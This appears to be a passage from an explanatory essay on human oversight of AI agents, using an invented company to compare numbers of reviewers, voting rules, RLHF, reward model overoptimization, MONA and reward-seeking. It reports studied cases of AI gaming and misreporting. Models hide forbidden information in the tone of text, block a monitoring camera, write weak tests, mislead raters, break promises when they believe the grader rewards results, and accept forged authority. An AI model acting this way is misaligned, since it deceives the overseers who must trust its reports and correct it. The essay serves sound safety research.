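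Olsen and Goodrich also expect interaction effort to rise as robots are added, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people manage. Those models combine how long a robot can work alone with how long the person thinks it can, and the larger the gap between the two, the further the number of robots people actually manage falls below the limit. An overseer who checks the 45-minute agent every 20 minutes can handle only five like it, and one who leaves it for 90 minutes will find that it has been stuck for 45 minutes.

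The main weakness of fan-out for oversight is that it measures whether robots keep working, not whether they are doing the right thing. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that moves quickly toward its target while heading into a dead end. An AI that raises revenue by making refunds harder to get would seem to need no attention, so its fan-out would be very high.

### Ratios in practice

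In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 driverless cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026), so the ratio may have changed. The Chinese company Pony.ai has increased the number of cars per remote safety operator from 20 to 30, according to Huxiu's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026).

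Waymo's assistants answer questions that the cars send them rather than watching the cars, and a car can reject their advice. If each answer took one minute, 70 people could just keep up with one question from every car every 43 minutes. Outsiders can't tell how close the cars come to that rate, because all seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

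High ratios are safer for cars than for many other machines, because a car that can't reach anyone can usually pull over. But human answers can be wrong. The Senate report describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The companies had all said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. An AI that is allowed to reject bad answers may still follow them, and it may also reject good ones. The example company's AI should be able to object to an answer and ask for a second overseer, but the overseers should make the decision.

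Anthropic's mathematical work had an even higher ratio of agents to researchers. One researcher directed dozens of agents for the September 2026 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and no researcher steered the 1,000 agents that reproduced it. Martin explains that one of those agents was the lead, and the other 999 were told to ask it if a task was unclear. People supplied the 60 statements to prove, and a grader checked every submitted proof. The ratio therefore offers little guidance for a company whose contracts software can't check that way.

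### Several reviewers for one decision

More people can also judge the same action, so that one might notice what the others miss. How much this helps depends on how many of them must object to block it.

Take the 13.6 percent catch rate from Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts. If reviewers with that catch rate judge independently and any one of them can veto, *n* of them catch a harmful action with probability

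1 − (1 − 0.136)ⁿ

If one objection is enough, three reviewers catch 35.5 percent, and it takes 16 to exceed the 89 percent that the automated reviewer caught alone. If a majority has to object, three reviewers catch only 5 percent, which is less than one reviewer catches alone.

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet explained this in 1785 with what is now called the *jury theorem*. It applies to an odd number of voters who judge independently and are equally likely to be right. If each is right more than half the time, a majority of three or more is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as voters are added. If each is right less than half the time, adding voters eventually makes the majority almost certain to be wrong. Five reviewers who each catch 13.6 percent of harmful actions would catch 2 percent by majority vote, whereas five who each catch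 80 percent would catch 94 percent.

Hurried reviewers may still be right about most requests, since most requests are harmless. The theorem applies separately to harmful and harmless actions, and a majority rule makes these reviewers worse at judging harmful actions and better at judging harmless ones. Suppose each reviewer also wrongly refuses 2 percent of harmless actions. This rate is invented, as are the company's numbers. Of the company's 200 consequential actions a day, 198 are harmless.

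| Reviewers | Objections needed to refuse | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hurried | 1 | 13.6% | 4.0 |
| Three hurried | 2 | 5.0% | 0.2 |
| Three hurried | 1 | 35.5% | 11.6 |
| Sixteen hurried | 1 | 90.4% | 54.7 |
| One careful | 1 | 80% | 4.0 |
| Three careful | 2 | 89.6% | 0.2 |
| Two careful | 1 | 96% | 7.8 |

Sixteen hurried overseers who spend 1.8 minutes each use 29 minutes per action and block more than a quarter of harmless actions. Two careful overseers use 20 minutes per action, catch more harmful actions and block far fewer harmless ones. The company should therefore give one overseer enough time to judge properly before it adds a second.

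Letting any one overseer veto a decision makes sense when a missed harm does much more damage than a wrong refusal. Majority voting makes sense when the damage from each error is closer and the overseers are good. But with a single veto, the strictest overseer effectively decides, and the scorers in Zhang and Esposito's study showed how far two people's standards can differ.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

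These calculations assume that reviewers miss different things. Suppose that half of all harmful actions look so ordinary that nobody would refuse them, and that each hurried reviewer catches 27.2 percent of the other half. The average catch rate is still 13.6 percent. But if one veto is enough to block an action, three reviewers catch 31 percent, and neither 16 reviewers nor 1,000 can catch more than 50 percent.

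Anthropic's experiment provides some evidence that people are more likely to miss the dangerous commands that an automated reviewer also misses. The testers refused 14.6 percent of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5.2 percent of the few it missed.

Several AI reviewers can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A company that wants a second automated reviewer should choose one shown to catch different errors, because a reviewer from another brand may still miss the same ones.

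In most of the experiments with AI agents described so far, one person judged alone, so the best evidence on double-checking comes from other kinds of work. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. When hospital rules required a second nurse to check a dose, one nearly always did, but the check was rarely independent because the first nurse had usually told the second what to expect. Errors were not significantly less common in double-checked doses than in doses checked by one nurse.

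Taylor and Potts (2008) pooled studies of mammogram screening and found that a second reader, with someone to settle disagreements, raised cancer detection by roughly 2 to 15 percent and reduced the number of women called back for more tests. In the 1990s, Adam Porter and colleagues randomly varied how many people inspected new code on a real software project. Two inspectors did better than one, but four did no better than two.

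People may also check less carefully when they know that somebody else will look. If two overseers each catch 55 percent because they rely on each other, together they do no better than one who catches 80 percent. So the second overseer shouldn't see the first one's answer, and preferably shouldn't know which requests have already been reviewed. It also helps to give the overseers different evidence, since two people who read the same false summary are likely to make the same mistake. For example, one could read the contract while the other calls the supplier.

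### Who can approve, and who can be compromised

Hiring more overseers to share the work can make the company less secure. Suppose that in any year each overseer has a 5 percent chance of being bribed, threatened or tricked into approving whatever an attacker wants, and that each is unavailable on one day in ten. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Approvals needed | Chance in a year that an attacker controls enough overseers | Chance on a given day that too few are available |
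|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All 3 | 0.01% | 27.1% |
| Any 1 of 17 | 58.2% | Almost zero |

Letting any one of the 17 overseers who could judge everything approve alone would be the least secure arrangement. Requiring two of three overseers to approve is about 20 times as secure as requiring one, and rarely delays the work. These figures assume that attackers reach overseers separately, but an AI that deceives its overseers through the daily summary reaches them all at once.

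An attacker may not need a real overseer if the AI accepts a fake one. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments in which Claude ran a vending machine business, later with a second AI agent as its "CEO". In the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, the business lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The newspaper's Joanna Stern reported that a colleague had produced fake board documents suspending the CEO's authority, and that the agents accepted them. The harness should verify who is giving an approval, because a good forgery can fool an AI that judges this from the wording of a message.

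### A few people with a powerful AI

All of these rules protect honest overseers from mistakes and attackers, but they don't help if the overseers agree to do something wrong. If all three principals want the refund page to be hard to find, the request will pass any vote they hold.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this concern to whole countries. People who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the government, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems can do that work, a leader may no longer need those people's consent.

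Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems that are personally loyal to the leader. Someone inside a developer could give a model a secret loyalty, which might be hard to find and could spread to later models that it helps build. Or a small group could keep the strongest AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone else can. They recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, test models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several parties.

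One reply is that replacing soldiers and officials would take a long time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, however fast the technology improves. If so, courts, legislatures and rival firms would have time to respond. But people would have to use that time, and the argument is less reassuring about a company that already runs on AI, since its leaders have fewer employees who could object.

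Another objection is that sharing powerful AI more widely gives more people the chance to steal or misuse it. This risk is real, but much of it comes from sharing the power to give orders. People can also share the power to inspect and refuse. For example, an outside auditor who can read every instruction and block a few kinds of action makes a coup harder, but doesn't gain an AI that could be used to launch one.

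Letting the AI decide which orders are legitimate is also risky. In a disputed election, both sides may claim to be the lawful government, and an AI that picks one exercises enormous power. A narrow rule avoids much of this risk. An AI can refuse to conceal actions from auditors, or to remove other people's right to object, without deciding who should govern.

Adding overseers helps prevent abuse only if the new ones have different interests from the existing ones. If three owners oversee the AI, adding a fourth owner gains little, but a customer representative would be a real check on them, even with a say only over refunds and cancellations.

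### A democracy as the overseer

Christiano pointed out that the overseer in his counterfactual loop could be any group of people, even a democracy, because the real answers can come long after the AI has acted on its predictions. If there were one question every ten days, a country could debate and vote on each one, but it would have to hold about 36 referendums a year.

The group of overseers could be much smaller than a country and still reflect its views. Suppose 60 percent of citizens would refuse a proposal after thinking about it. The majority of a randomly chosen panel would refuse it 65 percent of the time if the panel had three people, and 97 percent of the time if it had 100. A few such panels could answer real questions for the AI to learn from, and they would cost far less than referendums.

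This would make it much harder for a few people to use the AI for their own ends, but it would move some of their power to whoever writes the questions and briefs the panel. A majority can also mistreat a minority, and an AI that predicted the majority's votes perfectly would carry out that mistreatment. Most importantly, people have much less reason to accept losing a vote that an AI only predicted than losing a real election, which they took part in and can follow by organizing for the next one. Predicted votes seem reasonable for the many small decisions that follow from a policy, as long as people actually vote on the policy itself.

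### Rules that require two people

Most organizations want far fewer overseers than a democracy has, and the usual minimum is two. Banks require two people to release large payments, and two officers must act together to launch an American nuclear missile. Either person can block the action, which guards against both mistakes and abuse.

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, for example, covers systems that identify people remotely by their physical features, such as by matching a face in a crowd. Users may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, as quoted in Blue Note Logic's *Human oversight*. The requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

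The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June 2026, the EU postponed the obligations for this category of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026). So the Act does not yet require a second person to confirm a match.

The word "separately" is the most useful part of the rule to copy, because a second check helped little without it in Westbrook's study of nurses. But the rule's scope is narrow. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, and they find its oversight provisions poorly suited to systems meant to run largely without people. The example company's AI signs contracts and doesn't identify faces, so Article 14(5) wouldn't require a second approval for a contract of any size.

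### When the principals disagree

Two overseers who judge separately will sometimes disagree. Often one has noticed something the other missed, and a short discussion will settle it. But overseers can also want different things, and then the AI needs a rule for whose answer counts.

If every principal has a veto, the AI can't make an irreversible decision that any of them opposes. But a veto favors whatever happens when the AI does nothing. If a bad lease renews automatically on Friday, a principal who likes the lease can get it renewed by objecting to its cancellation until then. For such cases, the principals should decide in advance what happens if they can't agree.

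Majority voting avoids this deadlock, but it may not give a stable answer when there are more than two options. Suppose the company has $100,000 to spend on a warehouse, a price cut or a dividend.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal A | Warehouse | Price cut | Dividend |
| Principal B | Price cut | Dividend | Warehouse |
| Principal C | Dividend | Warehouse | Price cut |

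Two of the three overseers prefer the warehouse to the price cut, two prefer the price cut to the dividend, and two prefer the dividend to the warehouse. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner. If the AI first asks them to choose between the price cut and the dividend, the price cut wins and then loses to the warehouse. If it starts with the warehouse and the price cut, they end up with the dividend. An AI that favors growth could use the first order to get the warehouse without lying.

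No voting rule solves this completely. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet four modest conditions at once: producing a consistent ranking whatever people prefer, respecting unanimous preferences, ranking two options without regard to a third, and not letting one person dictate the result. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite later showed that under any non-dictatorial rule with at least three possible outcomes, a voter can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences.

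Combining answers works much better when the question is about a number and each principal prefers values nearer their own ideal. Suppose the three principals want the AI's spending limit to be $2,000, $5,000 and $20,000. The median, $5,000, would beat any other limit in a majority vote. The average is $9,000, but the third principal could raise it to almost $36,000 by asking for $100,000. The same exaggeration wouldn't change the median. For limits of this kind, the AI should use the median.

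Written reasons can conflict with votes too. For example, the principals might agree that a contract is worth signing only if both the supplier is reliable and the price is good.

| | Supplier is reliable | Price is good | Sign the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principal B | Yes | No | No |
| Principal C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

An AI would learn to avoid contracts like this one from the answers, but to seek them out from the reasons. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure that treats all people alike and all questions alike can always avoid such conflicts. The AI should report the conflict and follow the vote on the contract until the principals say otherwise, because a mistaken refusal is usually easier to correct than a mistaken signature.

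Pooling everyone's feedback still means using some rule to combine it, although pooling can hide the choice of rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024) that when a reward model learns from comparisons made by people who want different things, it in effect ranks options by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Suppose two principals rank the warehouse first, then the price cut, the dividend and a loyalty scheme. The third ranks the price cut first, then the dividend, the loyalty scheme and the warehouse. The price cut wins by seven points to six, although two of the three prefer the warehouse. If the dividend and the loyalty scheme weren't on the list, the warehouse would win. So an AI that writes the list of options could change the winner by adding proposals that nobody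 ranks first.

The principals can avoid many disagreements by dividing up the subjects, so that one decides on suppliers, another on prices and the third on how the company treats customers. This saves time and lets each of them learn a subject properly. But one compromised principal then controls a whole subject, and the subjects overlap. The reworded refund page affects both revenue and customers, so an AI that decides how to classify it can choose which principal judges it. An AI that one principal refuses could also take the same request to another. The harness can prevent this by attaching to each request any earlier refusals of it.

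### A fourth overseer for the example company

The company can combine these rules according to the stakes. For irreversible actions, two overseers judge separately and either can refuse. For reversible plans, the principal in charge of the subject decides, and either of the others can ask for a majority vote. All three principals must approve any change to the approval rules. When overseers disagree and no rule settles it, the AI pauses the action, sends all of them each side's reasons in its own words, and looks for a reversible step.

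To see what the second approval is worth, suppose that 1 percent of the 1,825 irreversible actions a year are harmful, or about 18. One overseer catches 80 percent of them. One harmful action in ten, however, is so well disguised that nobody would catch it. Each approval takes 20 minutes, and an overseer's time costs $200 an hour. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Overseers per irreversible action | Harmful actions that get through a year | Overseers' time a day | Average harm at which the last overseer added pays off |
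|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.7 | 100 minutes | – |
| Two | 2.0 | 200 minutes | $75,000 |
| Three | 1.8 | 300 minutes | $675,000 |

The second overseer is worth paying for if a harmful irreversible action costs the company more than $75,000 on average. The third hardly helps, because most of the harmful actions that still get past two overseers would fool anyone. To catch those, the company would do better to spend the money on outside evidence, such as a visit to the supplier's factory.

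The extra approvals raise the overseers' work from 326 minutes a day to 426, and a fourth overseer adds about ten minutes for reading the summary. Three people working two hours each can't cover the total of 436 minutes, but four can, with 44 minutes to spare. Since the company has to find a fourth overseer, it should look outside the three owners and their friends. A retired customer service manager with no shares in the company would have less reason than they do to welcome a sudden fall in refunds.

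## Using approvals to train the AI's objectives

A fourth overseer would help the example company stop more bad contracts, but refusing a contract doesn't change the aim that led the AI to propose it. Training the model on the overseers' answers could change that aim. Such training reliably changes how models behave, but it changes their aims less reliably, and it can teach a model to aim for the approval itself.

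### From ratings to a reward model

Developers call the standard method *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model that gives every answer a score r. They fit the scores so that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73 percent of the time. The main model then answers many new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and software adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually limit how far the main model can move from its starting version.

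A reward model lets developers train an AI while people judge only a small fraction of its behaviour. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having people rate less than 1 percent of what the agents did. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Those comparisons were quick because anyone can judge a backflip from a video lasting a second or two. The company's overseers need ten minutes to make an informed judgement.

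Training also affects cases that nobody rated, but if several aims would lead to the same approved behavior, the ratings don't determine which one the AI acquires. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. Similarly, if the plan that customers like best is also the most profitable in every case the company's overseers rate, the overseers' approvals can't teach the AI whether pleasing customers or making a profit matters more.

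People now supply only part of the reward. The rest comes from automated graders, such as tests that check whether a program works and models that judge other models' output, and these have weaknesses too. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. When they rewarded each investigation separately, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. It did much better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and some targets had no hidden bad behavior, scoring 72.7 for audit quality compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The company's overseers could likewise compare two versions of a plan instead of approving one.

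### Why old ratings go stale

A reward model is accurate only for answers like those that people rated. As training changes the main model, its answers become less like the rated ones, and more of the scores are wrong. Training then favors the answers whose scores are too high.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected all the human ratings before training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent learns. By 2022, Anthropic was updating its reward models and chat models about once a week with new human ratings.

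Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Having people judge so many answers would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for them, and its judgements trained smaller reward models. The researchers then used a small reward model to pick the best of many answers and checked how good the gold model found the winner. As they picked from more and more answers, the true gain in quality followed a curve:

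gain = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the original model would usually write. The number α describes how useful the reward model is at first, and β describes how quickly its errors reduce that usefulness as d grows. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented numbers), the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, then falls to 0.8 when d is 4 and to zero when d is 5. The small model's scores keep rising throughout, so a developer who watched only those would think the answers were still improving. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of d inside the brackets.

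How long a set of ratings lasts therefore depends on how far training moves the model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance grows with the number of ratings. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and they prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. If K is much smaller than log(pM), the developer wastes some of the ratings. If it is much larger, the extra movement can't add to the gain and may reduce it.

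Tests of this used up to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This curve explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation, even in tests where a third of the labels were wrong. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well. On either curve, each doubling of the comparisons adds at most as much gain as the one before.

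A developer who follows this result would collect new ratings whenever the model has moved about as far as the old ones allow, which could take a day or a year. The result doesn't show how much collecting new ratings every week would help, because the theory assumes the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance. Aouad and colleagues leave collecting ratings during training and testing on real people's preferences to future work.

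### Agents that do what an overseer would approve

Most training uses approval to steer a model toward a further aim, such as being helpful. Christiano suggested making approval the only aim. In his example, an AI called Arthur works for a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

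Christiano expects this to fail more gently than giving Arthur a goal. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from Hugh and resist correction. But if Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur just does careless work, and Hugh will probably notice. Arthur will also help fix his own flaws if Hugh approves of that. The drawback is that Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both of them. If Arthur sees a winning chess move that Hugh would always consider a blunder, he won't play it.

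Hugh also has to rate actions on a graded scale. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead rate a safe detour 0.995 even when the bridge is sound, Arthur takes the detour. The example company's overseers would repeat the mistake of all-or-nothing ratings if they rewarded contracts that turned out well, because a contract with a 1 percent chance of bankrupting the company would be fully rewarded 99 times out of 100.

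Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a way to train such an AI with only occasional ratings. Model A proposes an action, and 99 percent of the time the system takes it. The rest of the time, model B may challenge the proposal. If B doesn't, the system takes the action and B scores 0. If B does, a person, with help from other AI assistants, judges A's proposal and B's challenge and gives each model +1 or −1. The system then drops the action and asks A for another. Since A is scored only when a person judges its proposal, it learns to propose what a person would rate highly. B learns to challenge only when a person would agree.

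In the example company, B would see about 100 of the 10,000 actions a day. If it challenged one in ten, the overseers would have to make ten ratings a day. But B would see an irreversible action only once every 20 days, so the company would still need to approve irreversible actions separately.

The scheme works only if the AI can explain its actions nearly as well as it can choose them. This may be impossible for some skills. Christiano's example is a drone, which is probably much easier to train on how well it flies than on its reasons for each movement. The scheme also requires that a person with AI help can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

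The most serious objection is that an AI searching for the highest rating may find an action that wins approval by misleading or threatening the rater. Christiano once proposed passing A's and B's messages through a less intelligent filter, but dropped the idea because A and B might find ways to communicate with the filter. He now relies mainly on the assistants to expose such tricks, and admits that nobody knows how well this would work once AIs are much smarter than their users. An AI that instead learned to imitate what its overseer would do would have less reason to look for ways to fool the overseer, but it would be hard to train for tasks that AIs can do far better than people or must do very differently.

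### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Some tricks take several steps, and the people rating each step may see nothing wrong. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the incentive for such tricks without having to detect them. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows from it, while MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

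ordinary training: maximize (reward now + all later rewards)

MONA: maximize (reward now + overseer's estimate of how useful this step will be)

For example, if the company trained its AI on quarterly revenue, rewording the refund page would earn the AI reward for every refund that customers then failed to claim. With MONA, the AI would be rewarded only if an overseer read the new wording and thought, before seeing any results, that it would help the company. The AI can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to its overseers.

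Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, using the same ratings for both.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests so simple that bad code passes | Write varied tests and better code |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | Hide the nationality in the tone of the text | Decide without the nationality |
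| Push one of two blocks into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera, then push in both | Push in one block |

The loan task used invented data in which nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. The model trained with MONA did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality. The model trained the ordinary way did better, but it did much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none for either model. In the block task, each block earned 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01, so ordinary training made it worth taking up to 100 extra steps to get the second block in.

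These experiments show that the method can work, but not how often it would work in a real business. The two language tasks had only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a weak model by current standards. In the coding task, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so it would have something to learn.

MONA works only if the overseer's estimate doesn't depend on what happened afterwards. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result counted as the approval. The trick came back because the copy also responded to the text's tone. This requirement is a problem for the example company, because its overseers would find it easiest to rate plans at periodic reviews, when they already know the results.

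There is also a case for basing ratings on results. Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that raters should see a simulation of an answer's consequences before rating it, so that they don't reward advice that only sounds good. Farquhar and colleagues reply that it is safer to base ratings on foresight and deal with pleasant-sounding answers in other ways, since these answers are usually easier to detect than a trick spread over several steps. The company's overseers could use past results to learn which kinds of plan to distrust, as long as they never change the rating of a step the AI has already taken.

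MONA's main drawback is that it limits the AI's initiative. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An AI trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, since no overseer would have rated it highly. Letting the AI explain an unusual idea before the overseer rates it would keep overseers from rejecting some good ideas, but it would also reward persuasive explanations of bad ones.

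The method also doesn't stop tricks that take a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest making each step the largest unit that people can judge accurately. In January 2025, they thought that existing systems didn't need MONA and that developers should improve monitoring first, but they wanted MONA to be ready for AIs whose strategies people can't understand.

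### Inspecting a model while it learns

Overseers can also examine the model itself during training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a plan that combines training with "intermittent oversight". The model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model, so as the model improves, that person can do more and sets a stronger example. Whenever the example changes, the person uses an earlier version of the model to help study the current one's internal workings and try to provoke dangerous behavior.

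The inspections have to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it starts, because a model that is already deceptive may hide the evidence. The right interval depends on how fast training changes the model. Three inspections a week may be too few during intense training but would be more than enough for a model whose weights no longer change.

The person and the earlier version together are always at least as capable as the example the model learned from. But the model may find more efficient methods and overtake them, and deception may be easier to hide than to find. Hubinger suggests checking for something simpler that would rule deception out, such as whether the model chooses its answers by a fixed standard instead of by their consequences. MONA has a similar aim, but it only removes a reason to plan for later rewards and doesn't verify that the model has no such plans.

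Developers could also use the inspection results as a reward, which Hubinger lists as a separate proposal. This might remove bad behavior faster, but it could also teach the model to pass inspections. Farquhar and colleagues describe an AI that learns to make money by sending malicious software. If its developers penalize it whenever a scanner detects the code, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Using inspections only to decide whether to stop training seems safer, but a developer who keeps restarting until a model passes is still selecting for models that pass.

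A small company usually can't inspect any of this. If it rents its AI, it can only ask the developer how often such inspections took place and what they found.

### Learning to please the grader

Training on approval can make a model more convincing without making it better at its tasks. In a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, people had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The example company's overseers spend about as long on a typical request as these people did.

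A model can win approval this way without knowing what a grader is. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, from *reward-seeking*, working out what will score well and acting on it. A model that could cheat on a test but refrains because a grader would notice is reward-seeking without reward hacking. It behaves well as long as it expects someone to notice. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models already reward hack routinely, for example by training on the test data or downplaying problems.

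Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy trained on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. In one test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then do a task that required the tool. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise, and is based on the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

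| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only under that belief would have thought training had improved it. The same method showed a larger effect in a model that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. On a question of coding style, that model's preference for the grader's choice over other people's rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

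The o3 versions came from an unfinished model, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. It may also not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. One attempt by one person doesn't settle the question, but it suggests that the amount or kind of training matters.

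The variety of the training could explain part of this. Suppose a model practices for 10,000 rounds, split evenly among 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind is rewarded in at most 100 rounds, but a habit of working out what the grader wants could help in all 10,000. *Physics of RL*, a post, also concludes from a simple mathematical model that varied enough training can make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. If more variety does favor reward-seeking, developers face a difficult choice, because varied training is also the usual remedy for a model that has learned too narrow an aim, like the agent that ran to the right.

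### When a few people's approvals are the reward

Suppose the example company's AI can propose a bad contract openly or disguise the problem. Overseers refuse 80 percent of the open ones but approve all the disguised ones. If an approval earns 1 point and a refusal earns 0, an openly bad contract earns 0.2 points on average and a disguised one earns 1. Training on these points would make disguised contracts more common, even if every overseer did their best and the AI started with no wish to deceive them.

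A small group probably makes this worse. If thousands of strangers rate a model's answers, a trick that fools one will often fail with the next. The company's AI is overseen by the same few people every day, so it could learn that one principal never reads the delivery terms and another approves almost anything on Fridays. Dividing the subjects among the principals would save them time, but the AI would then have to learn only one person's blind spots for each subject.

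Defenders of approval training can fairly answer that most proposals win approval because they are good. As long as honest work is the easiest way to get a high rating, training on ratings mostly teaches honest work. This gives the principals a reason to train on the decisions they are best able to judge, and to review fewer decisions but spend longer on each. The argument is less reassuring for contracts the principals can't follow, because a good explanation then earns the same rating as a good contract.

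The principals could also choose not to train the AI on approvals. Their refusals would still stop bad actions, and the AI would not be trained to get past them. But they would have to accept whatever aims the developer gave it, including any excessive interest in revenue. They could instead train the AI only to *predict* their answers. This rewards a correct prediction of "no" as much as one of "yes", so it doesn't reward the AI for getting approval. That protection is lost if the AI then searches through thousands of plans for the one most likely to get a "yes", because the predictor then serves as a reward model.

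The company could also pool ratings with other companies that use the same AI. A hundred firms of the same size would produce a hundred times as many ratings, and their overseers would have different blind spots. But the AI would learn what the average firm wants. If the other 99 firms like hidden cancellation buttons, the company's refusals will have little effect on what the AI learns.

### A year of the company's ratings

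Once the AI predicts most of its overseers' answers, they judge far fewer than 36 decisions a day. (The company's numbers are invented.)

| What the overseers judge | Decisions a day | Decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Plans the AI is unsure about, plus one chosen at random | 4 | 1,460 |
| Irreversible actions | 5 | 1,825 |
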